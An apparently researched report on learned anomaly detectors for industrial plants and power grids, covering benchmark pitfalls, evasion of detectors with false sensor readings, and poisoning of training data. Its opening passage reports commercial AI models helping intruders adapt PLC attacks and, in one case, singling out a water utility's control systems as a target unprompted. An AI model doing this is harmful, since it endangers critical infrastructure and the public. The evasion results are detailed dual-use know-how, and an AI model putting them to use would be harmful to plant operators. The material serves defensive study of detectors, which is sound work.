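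In an experiment, Forescout's researchers used AI for one difficult technical step, adapting an existing attack on one industrial controller to a similar controller. ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories* reports that this took 8 hours and 32 minutes and that using the AI cost $535.74. But people had to steer the AI away from dead ends, and Forescout's head of research told Cybersecurity Dive that it needed a researcher's help to decide what to exploit and how.

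In August 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts to investigate industrial controllers in the United States and develop ways of attacking them. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs* adds that the activity was mainly reconnaissance and testing, not confirmed destructive attacks.

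A case in Mexico suggests that AI can also help intruders recognise which systems are worth attacking. In January 2026, intruders used commercial AI models against a water utility in Monterrey. According to Claw Times's summary of an investigation by the industrial security company Dragos, one model identified the control systems as a valuable target without being asked to look for them. This account is second-hand, and after identifying such a target, intruders would still have to do much more to control the systems.

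Industry warnings go further than these results. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* (November 2026) says that attackers are using AI to target industrial controllers faster than traditional defences can keep up. It draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, which provide a useful record of expert opinion but don't measure the speed of either side. Experts interviewed for *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) agree that AI is sharply lowering the barrier for attackers, but they also expect it to help defenders protect equipment that has always been difficult to secure.

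The published results of these tests cover planning an attack, entering a network or operating equipment. They include no success rate for supplying false readings that a state estimator or learned detector would accept. AI may well make supplying such readings easier too, particularly by helping intruders gain access to more devices. But a skilled intruder would still need to know the grid's current configuration and control hundreds of its measurements, so a 90% success rate at planning attacks doesn't imply a 90% chance of deceiving a control room.

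## How learned detectors work and how they are tested

Most learned detectors read one sample or a short run of samples, calculate what the readings should have been, and combine the differences into a score, which they compare with a threshold. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Where Does Detection Fail?* that a weakness at any step can cause a detector to miss an attack. Its model of normal operation may be out of date, the attack may barely change the differences, or the score and threshold may make poor use of those differences.

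Detectors also differ in the regularities they check. Erba and Tippenhauer (2020), in *No Need to Know Physics*, use the term spatial consistency for agreement between sensors, such as a tank's level rising when water flows in. Temporal consistency means that each reading follows plausibly from earlier ones. Statistical properties include a sensor's usual average and noise. The PASAD detector processes each sensor separately, so it can't detect when two sensors' readings conflict.

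### Reconstruction models

A reconstruction model compresses the readings into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild the originals. Engineers train it on normal operation, so it learns a compression that works well for normal readings and, they hope, badly for others. For a sample *x* and its reconstruction *x̂*, the reconstruction error is

*E*(*x*) = Σ (*x*ᵢ − *x̂*ᵢ)²

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the simplest method of this kind. It finds the few directions in which normal readings vary most and replaces each sample with the nearest point in the space those directions span.

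Suppose two flow meters on either side of a filter normally agree, with readings that vary around 10 cubic metres an hour. PCA with one component learns that the two rise and fall together, so it replaces both readings with their average. The error is below 0.1 for 99% of normal samples, and engineers use 0.1 as the threshold.

| Situation | Readings | Reconstruction | Error | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
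| Normal | 11.0, 11.2 | 11.1, 11.1 | 0.02 | No |
| Meters disagree | 11.0, 9.0 | 10.0, 10.0 | 2.00 | Yes |
| Meters agree on an unusual flow | 15.0, 15.0 | 15.0, 15.0 | 0.00 | No |

In the second row, each reading is ordinary by itself, and only the combination is wrong. In the third, the error is zero even though the flow has never been that high, which is the weakness Xiao and Weng pointed out in reconstruction scores. An upper limit on each meter would catch this particular case.

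An autoencoder is a neural network that does the same job by passing the readings through a narrow middle layer. It can learn curved relationships, while PCA learns only straight-line ones, but that advantage may not matter much in practice. Kravchik and Shabtai (2019), in *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks*, tested both on SWaT, the water-treatment testbed. The autoencoder had an F1 score of 0.844 and PCA 0.817, but PCA improved to 0.879 when it processed seven consecutive samples together. PCA's performance surprised them, and they suggested that many relationships between SWaT's sensors are linear.

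### Forecasting models

A forecasting model predicts the next readings from recent ones, and the anomaly score depends on how far the actual readings are from the prediction. A recurrent network processes samples in order and carries a summary of the past from each step to the next. The best-known type is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. A convolutional network slides short filters along the readings to find patterns, such as a sudden rise, wherever they occur.

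Kravchik and Shabtai divide each sensor's prediction error by the largest error that sensor had in training:

*R*ᵢ = |*y*ᵢ − *ŷ*ᵢ| / (largest training error for sensor *i*)

Here *y*ᵢ is the actual reading and *ŷ*ᵢ the predicted one. The detector raises an alarm only if the largest of these ratios stays above the threshold for a set time, so a brief disturbance doesn't trigger it. The threshold and the time are chosen together so that false alarms on a separate set of normal data stay below a limit.

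Detectors that rely on forecasting can miss false readings in slow processes. A tank's level five seconds from now will be close to its present level, so a network can predict well by roughly copying the last reading, even if that reading is false. Kravchik and Shabtai found that networks trained on one sensor at a time mainly detected abrupt changes. Predicting further ahead revealed more attacks but caused more false alarms.

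### Distance and density methods

Other detectors compare a new sample directly with past normal samples. The *k*-nearest-neighbour method scores a sample by its distance to one of its nearest training samples, such as the fifth-closest. Local outlier factor compares the density of samples around the new sample with the density around its neighbours. This helps when a plant has several normal modes, some more variable than others.

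*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven detectors on SWaT, all trained only on normal data. F1 scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.88. An LSTM autoencoder scored highest but missed 20% of the attacked samples. Local outlier factor was second at 0.876 and missed 14%.

Ozbek and colleagues set each threshold to maximise the F1 score on separate data that included labelled attacks. Few plants have recordings of attacks on their own equipment, so most would have to set the threshold from normal data alone, as Kravchik and Shabtai did.

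### Supervised classifiers

A supervised classifier trains on labelled examples of both normal operation and attacks. Its score is usually an estimated probability of attack, and the threshold might be 50%. A random forest, for example, consists of hundreds of decision trees that each vote on a sample's class.

Labelled training data can greatly improve detection. *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Zhong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained a deliberately simple supervised network on earlier data from five public datasets and tested it on later data from the same datasets. Its average score was 39% above that of detectors trained only on normal data. But the later data may contain attacks that resemble the earlier ones. *A False Sense of Security?* (Kus, Wolsing and colleagues, 2022) tested supervised detectors on types of attack left out of their training.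 Published detection rates for such detectors exceed 99%, but for some of the omitted types the rate fell to between 3.2% and 14.7%.

Both results are plausible. They suggest that a classifier is a good way to recognise attacks that have happened before, but that a plant would still need a detector based on normal operation, or some other kind of check, to catch new ones.

### Graph networks

Most of these models treat the readings as a list. *Attention-Enhanced Graph Filtering for False Data Injection Attack Detection and Localization* (2026) argues that this wastes information in a power grid, where the layout determines which readings should affect each other. A graph network represents buses as points and lines as links. It starts with the readings at each bus, then repeatedly combines each bus's numbers with those of its neighbours. After three rounds, the result for a bus reflects conditions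 up to three lines away.

*A Transformer-Based Mixture-of-Experts Framework for False Data Injection Attack Detection and Localization* (2026) describes a detector that takes the strength of each link from the grid's admittance matrix, a table of how easily current flows between buses. The detector gives one answer for the whole grid and another for each bus, so operators also learn where to look. If no map of the process is available, as is common in water plants, a neural network such as GDN, a widely used research detector, can learn from the data which sensors are related.

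### Test data from water systems and model grids

Most published scores for industrial plants come from a few datasets. The Singapore University of Technology and Design built SWaT, a small, working six-stage treatment plant, and later WADI, a small water-distribution network. BATADAL comes from a simulated network with seven storage tanks.

| Dataset | Sensor and actuator variables | Normal data | Attack data |
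|---|---:|---|---|
| SWaT | 51 | 7 days | 36 attacks in 4 days |
| WADI | 126 | About 14 days | 14 to 16 attacks |
| BATADAL | 43 | 365 days, hourly | 7 attacks in 87 days |

Researchers count attacks differently even within the same dataset. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) counts 41 attacks in SWaT, while *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* groups the labelled samples into 35 continuous segments.

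One of SWaT's attacks lasts about ten hours. SWaT records one sample a second and has about 54,600 attacked samples, so a detector that caught only this attack would have a recall above 0.6. The testers also usually didn't hide the changes they made to the state of the plant, as Kravchik and Shabtai note, so a good score on SWaT is weak evidence that a detector would catch an intruder who hides them.

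WADI is harder than SWaT. In *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026), the F1 score drops from 0.832 on SWaT to 0.615 on WADI, partly because three of WADI's attacks change the readings by less than the normal noise.

Research on grids mostly uses the IEEE model systems. These describe buses and lines but have no operating history, so researchers have to invent the changes in demand, the meter noise and the attacks. They have complete control and know the true state, but "normal" is whatever they chose to simulate. Simulated data can also be more consistent than measured data. Kravchik and Shabtai compared the distribution of each variable in the training and test data of two water datasets. All but one of the simulated variables in BATADAL matched closely, but many of the measured variables in SWaT did not.

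### Why published scores can mislead

Some scores on these datasets are close to perfect. *ASTRO* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.990 on SWaT but only 0.789 on WADI. A review, *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2025), lists two methods that exceed 0.97 on both.

The same kind of detector can score very differently in different papers. For a plain autoencoder on SWaT, Kravchik and Shabtai report an F1 of 0.844, Ozbek and colleagues report 0.867, and *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* reports 0.934. These differences are as large as many of the improvements reported for new designs.

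Part of the problem is a scoring practice called point adjustment, in which every sample of an attack counts as detected if the detector flags any one of them. SWaT's attacks are long, so even sparse random alarms will hit most of them at least once. Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, found that random guessing had an F1 of 0.963 on SWaT with point adjustment, higher than all seven published detectors they tested. Without the adjustment, its F1 fell to 0.218.

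Sarfraz and colleagues compared the detectors using the ordinary F1 score. PCA reached 0.833 on SWaT, ahead of GDN at 0.810 and a more elaborate network, TranAD, at 0.799. They also trained simple linear models to imitate the complex ones, and the imitations performed almost as well. On these datasets the models' complexity adds very little, though complex models may still be useful in a real plant.

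Even these scores are optimistic, because Sarfraz and colleagues, as is usual, chose the threshold that worked best on the test data. Scores also depend on which sensors are included. On WADI, GDN's F1 was 0.347 with all 127 sensors in one version of the data, and 0.571 with a selection of 112. Several papers use only some of WADI's sensors without explaining why.

*SoK* (2023), a review of how researchers evaluate industrial intrusion detection, concludes that the same detector can look excellent or poor on SWaT depending on the measure. It recommends reporting several measures and plotting the alarms over time.

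### Leakage and drift

The way researchers divide data into training and test sets can also inflate a detector's score. Consecutive samples are often nearly identical, so shuffling them before the split puts near-copies of training samples in the test set, a problem called leakage. Shuffling also hides the effect of drift, meaning any changes in the process between the time the training data was recorded and the time the detector is used.

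Hoque and colleagues measured how much these effects matter. Their study uses simulated grids with 14 and 118 buses, real traffic between control-centre equipment and substations, and a public set of paired recordings of network traffic and electrical measurements. It also includes experiments on deliberately altered inputs and slow changes, but the comparison of test methods uses only the paired recordings.

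These recordings have six classes: normal operation, false data injection, ransomware, password guessing and two kinds of remote access by an intruder. Hoque and colleagues cut the recordings into 1,529 half-second windows. They described each window with 34 numbers, such as the average voltage and the count of network packets, and trained a random forest of 300 trees to identify the class. They then changed only how they divided the data.

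| Test method | Training and test data | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---:|
| Shuffled | Windows mixed at random into five groups, each tested in turn | 0.96 |
| Time blocks | Five unbroken stretches of time, each tested in turn | 0.93 |
| Rolling | Trained on the past, tested on the next 15%, from eight starting points | 0.88 |
| Final hold-out | Trained on the first 75%, tested on the last 25% | 0.80 |

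Keeping the time blocks intact removes most of the near-copies and lowers the score by 0.03. Testing only on later data lowers it much further, so Hoque and colleagues conclude that drift matters more than leakage here. The rolling results, which ranged from 0.77 to 0.97, support this because they generally got worse for later test periods, even though the detector had more training data by then.

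The sizes of the two effects are less certain. The time-block and rolling scores each have a standard deviation of 0.06, twice the apparent effect of leakage, and the final hold-out is a single test on 381 windows. All the windows together cover less than 13 minutes. The loss of accuracy is surprisingly large for such a short period, but the data can't show how the detector would perform after a year of maintenance and changing seasons.

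The same thing happened with four other kinds of model:

| Model | Shuffled | Rolling | Fall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neural network using five consecutive windows | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| Random forest | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| Gradient boosting (trees that correct earlier trees) | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| Neural network using one window | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum of the inputs) | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.07 |

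The network that used five consecutive windows scored highest in the shuffled test, where it had the most opportunity to benefit from near-copies, and its score fell the most in the rolling test. The top four models in the rolling test scored within 0.03 of each other, so the choice of test method affected the scores more than the choice among those models.

Even 0.80 may be too high, because the dataset's creators recorded each class in a separate session, so a detector could learn to recognise the session instead of the attack. The two inputs that most influenced the random forest were the number of packets and their total size, which could easily differ between sessions for reasons unrelated to the attacks. Testing on later data doesn't solve this problem, because the later windows come from the same sessions. Hoque and colleagues therefore treat all their scores on this dataset as upper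 bounds.

The false data in these recordings was also easy to find. In one shuffled test, the detector identified every window of it. The injected values had raised the variation in the current readings to about 11 standard deviations above normal, so they were very different from the consistent errors that evade the residual test.

SWaT has both problems. Ozbek and colleagues used a random split for ten of their eleven detectors and acknowledge that it can separate neighbouring samples. The eleventh, an LSTM autoencoder, had the best score despite a stricter test. Kravchik and Shabtai dealt with drift by removing sensors whose readings differed too much between the training and test periods. An operator can't do this in advance because the future readings don't exist yet. Kravchik and Shabtai suggest comparing two halves of the training data instead and checking again during operation.

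A detector can also update its baseline for normal data as it runs. Shi and colleagues tested this with five detectors on three datasets, without retraining the underlying models. They measured the probability that a random attacked sample scores higher than a random normal one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The average was 0.751 without updates and 0.759 with updates in every case. Updating helped some detectors considerably but made others worse, because attack data gradually became part of the baseline, especially during the ten-hour attack in SWaT. Updating only in cases where normal scores had clearly drifted raised the average to 0.809. However, Shi and colleagues chose those cases after examining the whole recording, which an operator couldn't do.

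### How many alarms operators would get

At one sample a second, or 86,400 a day, a false-alarm rate of 1% produces 864 false alarms a day. If an operator took two minutes to check each one, checking them all would take almost 29 hours. To average one false alarm a day, the rate would have to be about 0.0012%. SWaT's seven days of normal data would contain only about seven false alarms at that rate, so it would be hard to confirm the rate with them.

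Slower sampling reduces the number of false alarms. On the real substation traffic, Hoque and colleagues' detector classified two-minute windows and had a false-alarm rate of 2.4%, or about six false alarms in an eight-hour shift, which they still don't consider acceptable for a control room. At one sample a second, the same rate would give about 690.

Requiring several abnormal samples in a row before raising an alarm also reduces false alarms, but it delays the alarm when an attack is real. Wrongly flagged samples tend to come in runs, for example while a pump starts or a sensor drifts, so the reduction is smaller than it would be if these errors were independent. With independent errors, a 1% rate would almost never produce five in a row.

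The actual false-alarm rate may also be far from the planned one. Shi and colleagues set thresholds that 1% of normal training samples would exceed. On SWaT's later normal data, four of the five detectors flagged between 78% and 80% of samples. At one sample a second, that is roughly 69,000 false alarms a day instead of 864. The fifth, GeCo, which derives an explicit model of the process from normal data, flagged only 1.3%. For one of the four, a threshold that adapted to recent scores reduced the rate to 3.3% while still detecting 71% of attacked samples, so the original threshold was mostly to blame.

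### What plants are known to use

Little public information exists about which learned detectors plants run. Ozbek and colleagues write that the use of these detectors is increasing, but don't name plants or products. The 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners shows that vendors and operators use machine learning in some form, but not that they use the research designs described here.

Some research comes closer to real conditions. According to Erba and Tippenhauer, the developers of PASAD tested it on data from a water-distribution plant in Sweden as well as on SWaT. Both tests used recorded data, and a detector in service would also have to run on the plant's own hardware. *Ti-iLSTM* (2026), which presents a small detector for industrial controllers, found that none of the SWaT studies it compared reported running time or memory use. Without those figures, the published scores are a poor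 guide to what would work inside a controller, though the omission matters less for a detector on a control-centre server.

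## What research shows about deceiving a detector while it runs

Most of the scores in the previous section come from attacks that nobody tried to hide. Since 2020, researchers have measured how well a detector works when an intruder alters readings to deceive the detector, mostly using the same few water datasets.

### How a plant differs from an image

Much of the research on evasion concerns image classifiers, where an attacker can usually change any pixel, spend hours on the calculation and retry after a failure. An intruder in a plant has fewer options. Erba and colleagues point out that such an intruder may control only some of the readings, because different controllers run different parts of the process. In a water network, for example, someone who has taken over a pumping station's controller can falsify the pump readings but not the level of the reservoir that the station fills,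 which may be kilometres away.

The false readings must agree with the remaining true readings and with the same sensors' previous readings. The intruder must also calculate them quickly. WADI records a sample every second, so values that take a minute to calculate no longer match the plant's current state. Trial and error is risky because each failed attempt may raise an alarm.

An intruder may want to hide a real attack or cause false alarms until operators stop trusting the detector. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2021) consider both goals in *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems*. Hiding an attack lowers recall, while false alarms lower precision. F1 and accuracy (the share of all samples classified correctly) can fall for either reason, so a large drop doesn't necessarily mean attacks went unnoticed.

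### Hiding an attack with partial access

Erba and colleagues trained an autoencoder on each of two datasets, WADI and BATADAL, with a false-alarm rate of about 1%. They then altered the readings recorded during physical attacks and measured recall, the share of attacked samples the detector still flagged, which shows how much an intruder could hide.

Researchers compared an intruder who replayed old readings from normal operation with a black-box intruder, who had observed the plant's normal data, and a white-box intruder.

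| Readings under the intruder's control | Replay | Black-box | White-box |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **WADI** (recall 0.68 with nothing hidden) | | | |
| All 82 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Those of one controller | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| 4, most favourable choice | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| **BATADAL** (recall 0.60 with nothing hidden) | | | |
| All 43 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Those of one controller | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
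| 4, most favourable choice | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.35 |

Replay works very well when the intruder controls every reading, and it requires no knowledge of the detector. When the intruder controls only some readings, replay can make the attack easier to detect. Replaying 25 of BATADAL's 43 readings raised the detector's recall from 0.60 to 0.94, because the other 18 still reflected the attack and contradicted the replayed ones. Erba and colleagues conclude that replay fails when the intruder controls less than about 95% of the readings.

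That figure isn't a reliable safety margin, because their results include exceptions. On WADI, replaying 4 well-chosen readings reduced recall to 0.44, which is lower than the 0.55 that resulted from replaying 70 of the 82 readings (85%). On BATADAL, replaying only one controller's readings reduced recall to 0.36.

In the best-known result, a white-box intruder reduced the detector's recall on WADI from 0.68 to 0.12 by altering only 4 of 82 readings. This was a best case for the intruder, who knew the detector completely and altered the 4 readings that the researchers had selected for each attack in hindsight. The result for an intruder limited to one controller assumes more realistic access and is equally bad for the defender. However, WADI has only three controllers, so one of them handles a large part of the plant.

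Keeping the detector's design secret offered limited protection. The same black-box false data also worked on two other kinds of detector trained on BATADAL. With all 43 readings altered, recall fell from 0.63 to 0.12 for an LSTM and from 0.67 to 0.18 for a convolutional network. The black-box intruder didn't need to observe the plant for long either, since 5% of the normal BATADAL data was enough to reduce the autoencoder's recall to 0.22, compared with 0.14 using all of it.

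Erba and colleagues also ran a live trial on the WADI testbed, repeating five physical manipulations from the dataset. The detector caught four of them when the readings were left unaltered, and none when the researchers altered the readings to hide the effects. This shows that false data can be produced fast enough to deceive a detector while it runs, but in this trial the intruder controlled all the readings.

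### Whether detectors check the physics at all

In their follow-up study, Erba and Tippenhauer tested four published detectors that do not use deep learning or an explicit physical model. They assumed an intruder who had recordings of normal operation but knew nothing about the physics of the process or the detector's threshold. The false signals were so crude that a human operator would easily have noticed them.

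Three of the four detectors missed them. Recall fell from 0.63 to 0.06 for PASAD, from 0.28 to zero for a detector that forecasts one sensor from its own past, and from 0.47 to almost zero for a detector that derives rules from the plant's data. The last result is the most surprising because that detector is meant to find contradictions between sensors. Falsifying 4 of its 43 readings was enough to reduce its recall to 0.01. Its rules described situations from its training data, so it raised no alarm when a situation matched none of them.

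The fourth detector was a support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary between normal and abnormal samples. It compared three sensors with one another and with their values 100 time steps later. Its recall stayed at 1.00 against all the crude signals. Replaying data from all three sensors reduced recall to zero, but replaying data from two reduced it only to 0.77.

Erba and Tippenhauer then removed parts of this detector to find out why it had resisted. One of the crude signals reduced recall to zero when the detector no longer compared readings over time, and all of them did when it used only one sensor. A version trained only on normal data resisted as well as the original, so the protection came from checking consistency over time and across sensors, not from training on examples of attacks.

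Both the failures and the success have caveats. Erba and Tippenhauer had to rebuild two of the detectors from their published descriptions, and their copy of the rule-based one did not match the original's published results on SWaT and WADI. The successful detector used three simulated sensors and had a false-alarm rate of 4%. Erba and Tippenhauer did not test it against an intruder who had studied the detector itself.

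### Supervised classifiers and rule checkers

The first tests on supervised classifiers in this field are much weaker evidence. Anthi, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Cybersecurity Defences in Industrial Control Systems*, used data from a small power-system testbed with two generators and four circuit breakers. They assumed an intruder who had the whole dataset but did not know which classifier was in use. They report that performance fell by 16 percentage points for a random forest and 20 for a single decision tree. But they also give the random forest's F1 score as 0.67 before and 0.57 after, a fall of only 10 points.

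These were the worst results among many settings. At most settings, altering the attack samples improved the random forest's score. The random forest flagged 56% of the altered attack samples at the worst setting and 95% at another.

The larger problem is that the random forest was unusable even without an attack, raising false alarms on 68% of normal, unaltered samples. It had scored 0.93 in cross-validation on the training data, another case of a high score that did not hold up on different data. The experiment was early evidence that supervised classifiers can be deceived, but it can't show how much protection a working one would lose.

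Jia and colleagues tested a more powerful intruder and added a second line of defence. The intruder was an insider who could alter every reading between the sensors and the controllers and knew everything about the detector, an LSTM that forecast the plant's readings. On SWaT, the largest alterations reduced the detector's accuracy from 89% to 29%.

Most of that fall came from false alarms, which cut precision from 0.96 to 0.12, while recall fell only from 0.86 to 0.84. Much smaller alterations, limited to 1% and to sensor readings, lowered recall further, to 0.53. On WADI the same alterations reduced recall only from 0.70 to 0.65. When the insider also altered the reported states of valves and pumps, recall rose to about 0.95 and false alarms increased sharply.

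The second line of defence was a rule checker, a common feature of industrial systems. It contained 23 rules that engineers had written for SWaT, such as one requiring an inlet valve to be open shortly after the tank's level becomes low. The rules caught 88% of the alterations that had been so effective against the LSTM. On the data that passed the rules, the LSTM's accuracy returned to 86%.

Jia and colleagues then adapted the false data so that it passed the rules too, and accuracy fell to 40%. But this attack relied on an insider who could check, without consequences, whether each attempt had passed. Erba and colleagues consider such probing unrealistic in a plant. The rules were also less varied in practice than their number suggests, since 71% of the detected alterations broke the same rule and seven rules never detected anything.

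Jia and colleagues ran their tests on recorded data, so the plant couldn't react. In their scenario, the controllers would also have received the false readings and might have opened or closed valves in response. The researchers acknowledge they didn't investigate whether deceiving the detector could cause the system to break down.

### Newer detectors

Newer detectors can still be deceived. *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (Xaviar and Ardakanian, 2025) tested the graph network GDN and a more elaborate successor, TopoGDN. It assumed that the plant protected its most important sensor and that the intruder could alter only five others. The table gives the F1 score for alarms about the protected sensor.

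| Detector and data | Unaltered | Random values in 5 sensors | Deliberate alteration of 5 sensors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GDN, SWaT | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| GDN, WADI | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| TopoGDN, SWaT | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| TopoGDN, WADI | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

The column for random values shows that random readings from the five sensors were enough to cause more than half of GDN's loss of accuracy on SWaT and almost three quarters of it on WADI. Much of GDN's problem is therefore that it copes badly with any faulty sensors. TopoGDN copes far better with random values but still loses a lot of accuracy when the alterations are deliberate.

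Xaviar and Ardakanian's intruder knows less about the detector than the white-box intruders of 2020 and 2021, but it knows which sensors the detector treats as related, can read every sensor in the plant, and can query the detector freely. The experiment measures stealth by the size of each alteration, not by whether the altered readings still obey the physics, so a separate rule checker might catch some of them, as it did in Jia and colleagues' experiment. Because the results are F1 scores, they don't show how much of the fall came from attacks the detector missed and how much from false alarms.

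In *Baiting AI* (2026), the intruder practises in a sandbox to avoid the risk of probing a live system. The paper covers five detectors, including a transformer (the type of network used in large language models), all trained on data from the researchers' own testbed. The sandbox is useful for finding weaknesses before an intruder does. How well it predicts real attacks depends on whether an intruder could obtain a copy of the detector good enough to practise on.

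*Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* used recordings from a real facility, a test loop for liquid sodium with 143 measured channels. The study added nine kinds of disturbance to these recordings and seven of the nine to data from a simulated chemical plant. It tested 11 detectors at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, or about three false alarms a day for a detector that checks a sample every 30 seconds.

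On the real facility, the best of four classical detectors (one was PCA) flagged essentially every altered sample for seven of the nine disturbances. The better of the two neural networks, an autoencoder and an LSTM, never flagged more than 12%. On the simulator, the neural networks detected between 34% and 100% for five of the seven disturbances. The study used the same settings everywhere, so better tuning might have helped the networks. The plant it covered was also almost always in a steady state, which favors simple methods.

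No detector flagged replayed readings, on either the facility or the simulator. The study replaced normal readings with older normal readings, which look much the same in a steady plant. Erba and colleagues found that partial replay often raised alarms, but they replayed readings during a physical attack, which the remaining sensors could reveal. The newer study therefore shows that replay itself leaves little trace, but it does not show that replay would hide an attack.

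These disturbances also weren't designed to deceive any particular detector. According to the paper, an intruder who adapted to the detector would be a stronger threat than anything measured in the study. There is therefore still no evidence from a real facility about this kind of intruder, which is the most worrying case.

The rest of the evidence is also narrow, coming from small testbeds and simulations rather than working water utilities or power companies. The experiments show that deception is possible under the stated conditions, but we can't use them to estimate how likely it is to succeed in a particular plant, especially since the most dramatic results usually assume complete knowledge of the detector or a very convenient choice of sensors.

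### What limits an intruder

The intruder's access is the factor a defender can influence most. In the one-controller tests, the white-box intruder reduced recall to 0.12 on WADI, which has three controllers, but only to 0.34 on BATADAL, which has nine. An intruder plausibly gains more from a single break-in when many sensors report through the same device, but the two systems differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

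An intruder who reaches the place where all the sensor data comes together may be able to alter every reading at once, even if the sensors are divided among many controllers. Erba and colleagues mention the historian and the computer running the detector as possible targets. Protecting those machines is therefore at least as important as protecting individual sensors.

Restricting what an intruder can observe helps the detector a little. When the black-box intruder could see only the compromised controller's readings instead of the whole plant's, the detector's recall rose from 0.36 to 0.45 on WADI and from 0.34 to 0.39 on BATADAL.

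Related sensors help only if the detector compares their readings. Erba and Tippenhauer's results suggest looking for a detector that checks readings against one another and over time, then testing that it does. These comparisons can also create a weakness. A graph network's alarm for a sensor depends partly on neighbouring sensors, so protecting that sensor alone doesn't protect its alarm. Xaviar and Ardakanian conclude that protecting an important sensor is useless if its neighbours remain exposed, but this goes too far because the controller and the operators still receive that sensor's true reading.

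Using several detectors helps if they measure different things. In the sodium-loop study, a detector that scored only how fast readings changed missed a sensor stuck at a wrong value. A stuck sensor's readings change less than a healthy one's, so the detector scored them as less anomalous than normal data. A second detector of the same kind would have missed the fault too. PCA, which compares the values themselves, separated the stuck readings from normal ones perfectly.

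Engineers could test their own detector as Erba and colleagues did, by treating each controller's readings in turn as false and measuring how much recall remains. This would show which single controller, if compromised, would weaken detection the most, which an overall F1 score can't show.

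## What happens when the training data is corrupted

The previous section covered detectors that learned from correct data but later missed false readings. In poisoning, an attacker corrupts the training data itself. If that data includes an attack labelled as normal, the detector may later classify a similar attack as normal, even if the intruder does nothing to hide it. The same thing can happen by accident, because archives can contain mislabelled records.

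### How attack records end up labelled as normal

A training set usually comes from several places. Ozbek and colleagues list exports from the historian, archived sensor readings, alarm logs, operators' notes and files from engineering workstations. Engineers align the timestamps, merge the files, mark the periods when something was wrong and remove unusable rows. If the detector learns only from normal data, they also discard the marked periods.

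Any of these steps can leave attack records in the training data. Suppose an intruder interferes with a pump from 14:00 to 14:40, but the clock behind the operators' log is ten minutes fast. The log then shows the attack running from 14:10 to 14:50, so the first ten minutes stay in the training set. At one sample a second, that is 600 attack records labelled as normal. If nobody noticed the attack, it has no label and all its records stay in.

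Someone with access to the historian could also alter stored readings without affecting the running process, so operators might have no reason to check them.

Training data is often contaminated even in public research datasets. *Supervision Recovery for Time Series Anomaly Detection via Context-Anchored Pairing* (2026) reports anomalies in the training data for 122 of the 259 time series in a widely used Yahoo collection.

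Attacks mislabelled as normal are a particular problem for detectors trained only on normal data, because these detectors treat every training record as an example of normal operation. A supervised classifier also learns from correctly labelled attacks, which may outweigh a few mistakes.

### Eleven detectors trained on contaminated data

Ozbek and colleagues' comparison of eleven detectors on SWaT, published in August 2026, was mainly a test of this problem. They trained each detector on normal data that they had contaminated in one of three ways:

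- **Random injection** added randomly chosen attack records, labelled as normal.
- **Similarity-targeted injection** added the attack records closest to the average normal reading.
- **Feature noise** added small random errors to some of the normal records.

The number of contaminated records was equal to 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the clean training set. For the detectors that used the whole training set, 1% was about 2,800 records, or 46 minutes of readings. The simulated intruder could change only the training data. Ozbek and colleagues used separate, correctly labeled data to set the thresholds and test the detectors.

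The table gives each detector's F1 score and the share of attacked samples it missed, both after training on clean data. The last column gives each detector's lowest F1 score in any of the twelve contaminated settings. All figures are averages of three runs.

| Detector | Basis of the score | Clean F1 | Missed, clean | Lowest F1 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LSTM autoencoder | Reconstruction error over 30 samples | 0.88 | 20% | 0.44 |
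| Local outlier factor | Density compared with neighbours | 0.88 | 14% | 0.22 |
| Angle-based detection | Variation in angles to nearby samples | 0.87 | 20% | 0.20 |
| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error of one sample | 0.87 | 20% | 0.57 |
| *k*-nearest neighbour | Distance to the fifth-closest sample | 0.85 | 23% | 0.20 |
| One-class support vector machine (SVM) | Position relative to a learned boundary | 0.81 | 29% | 0.75 |
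| PCA | Reconstruction error of one sample | 0.81 | 31% | 0.77 |
| Histogram method (HBOS) | Rarity of each sensor's value, taken separately | 0.77 | 34% | 0.76 |
| Cluster-based outlier factor | Distance to clusters of normal samples | 0.75 | 39% | 0.57 |
| Isolation forest | Number of random cuts needed to isolate a sample | 0.73 | 42% | 0.73 |
| Minimum covariance determinant | Distance from a centre calculated without outliers | 0.73 | 32% | 0.60 |

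The five detectors that scored best with clean training data were also among those whose scores fell the most. Random injection at 1% reduced the LSTM autoencoder's F1 from 0.88 to 0.44, local outlier factor's from 0.88 to 0.40, *k*-nearest neighbour's from 0.85 to 0.34 and angle-based detection's from 0.87 to 0.31. The plain autoencoder's F1 fell more gradually and was lowest at 10%.

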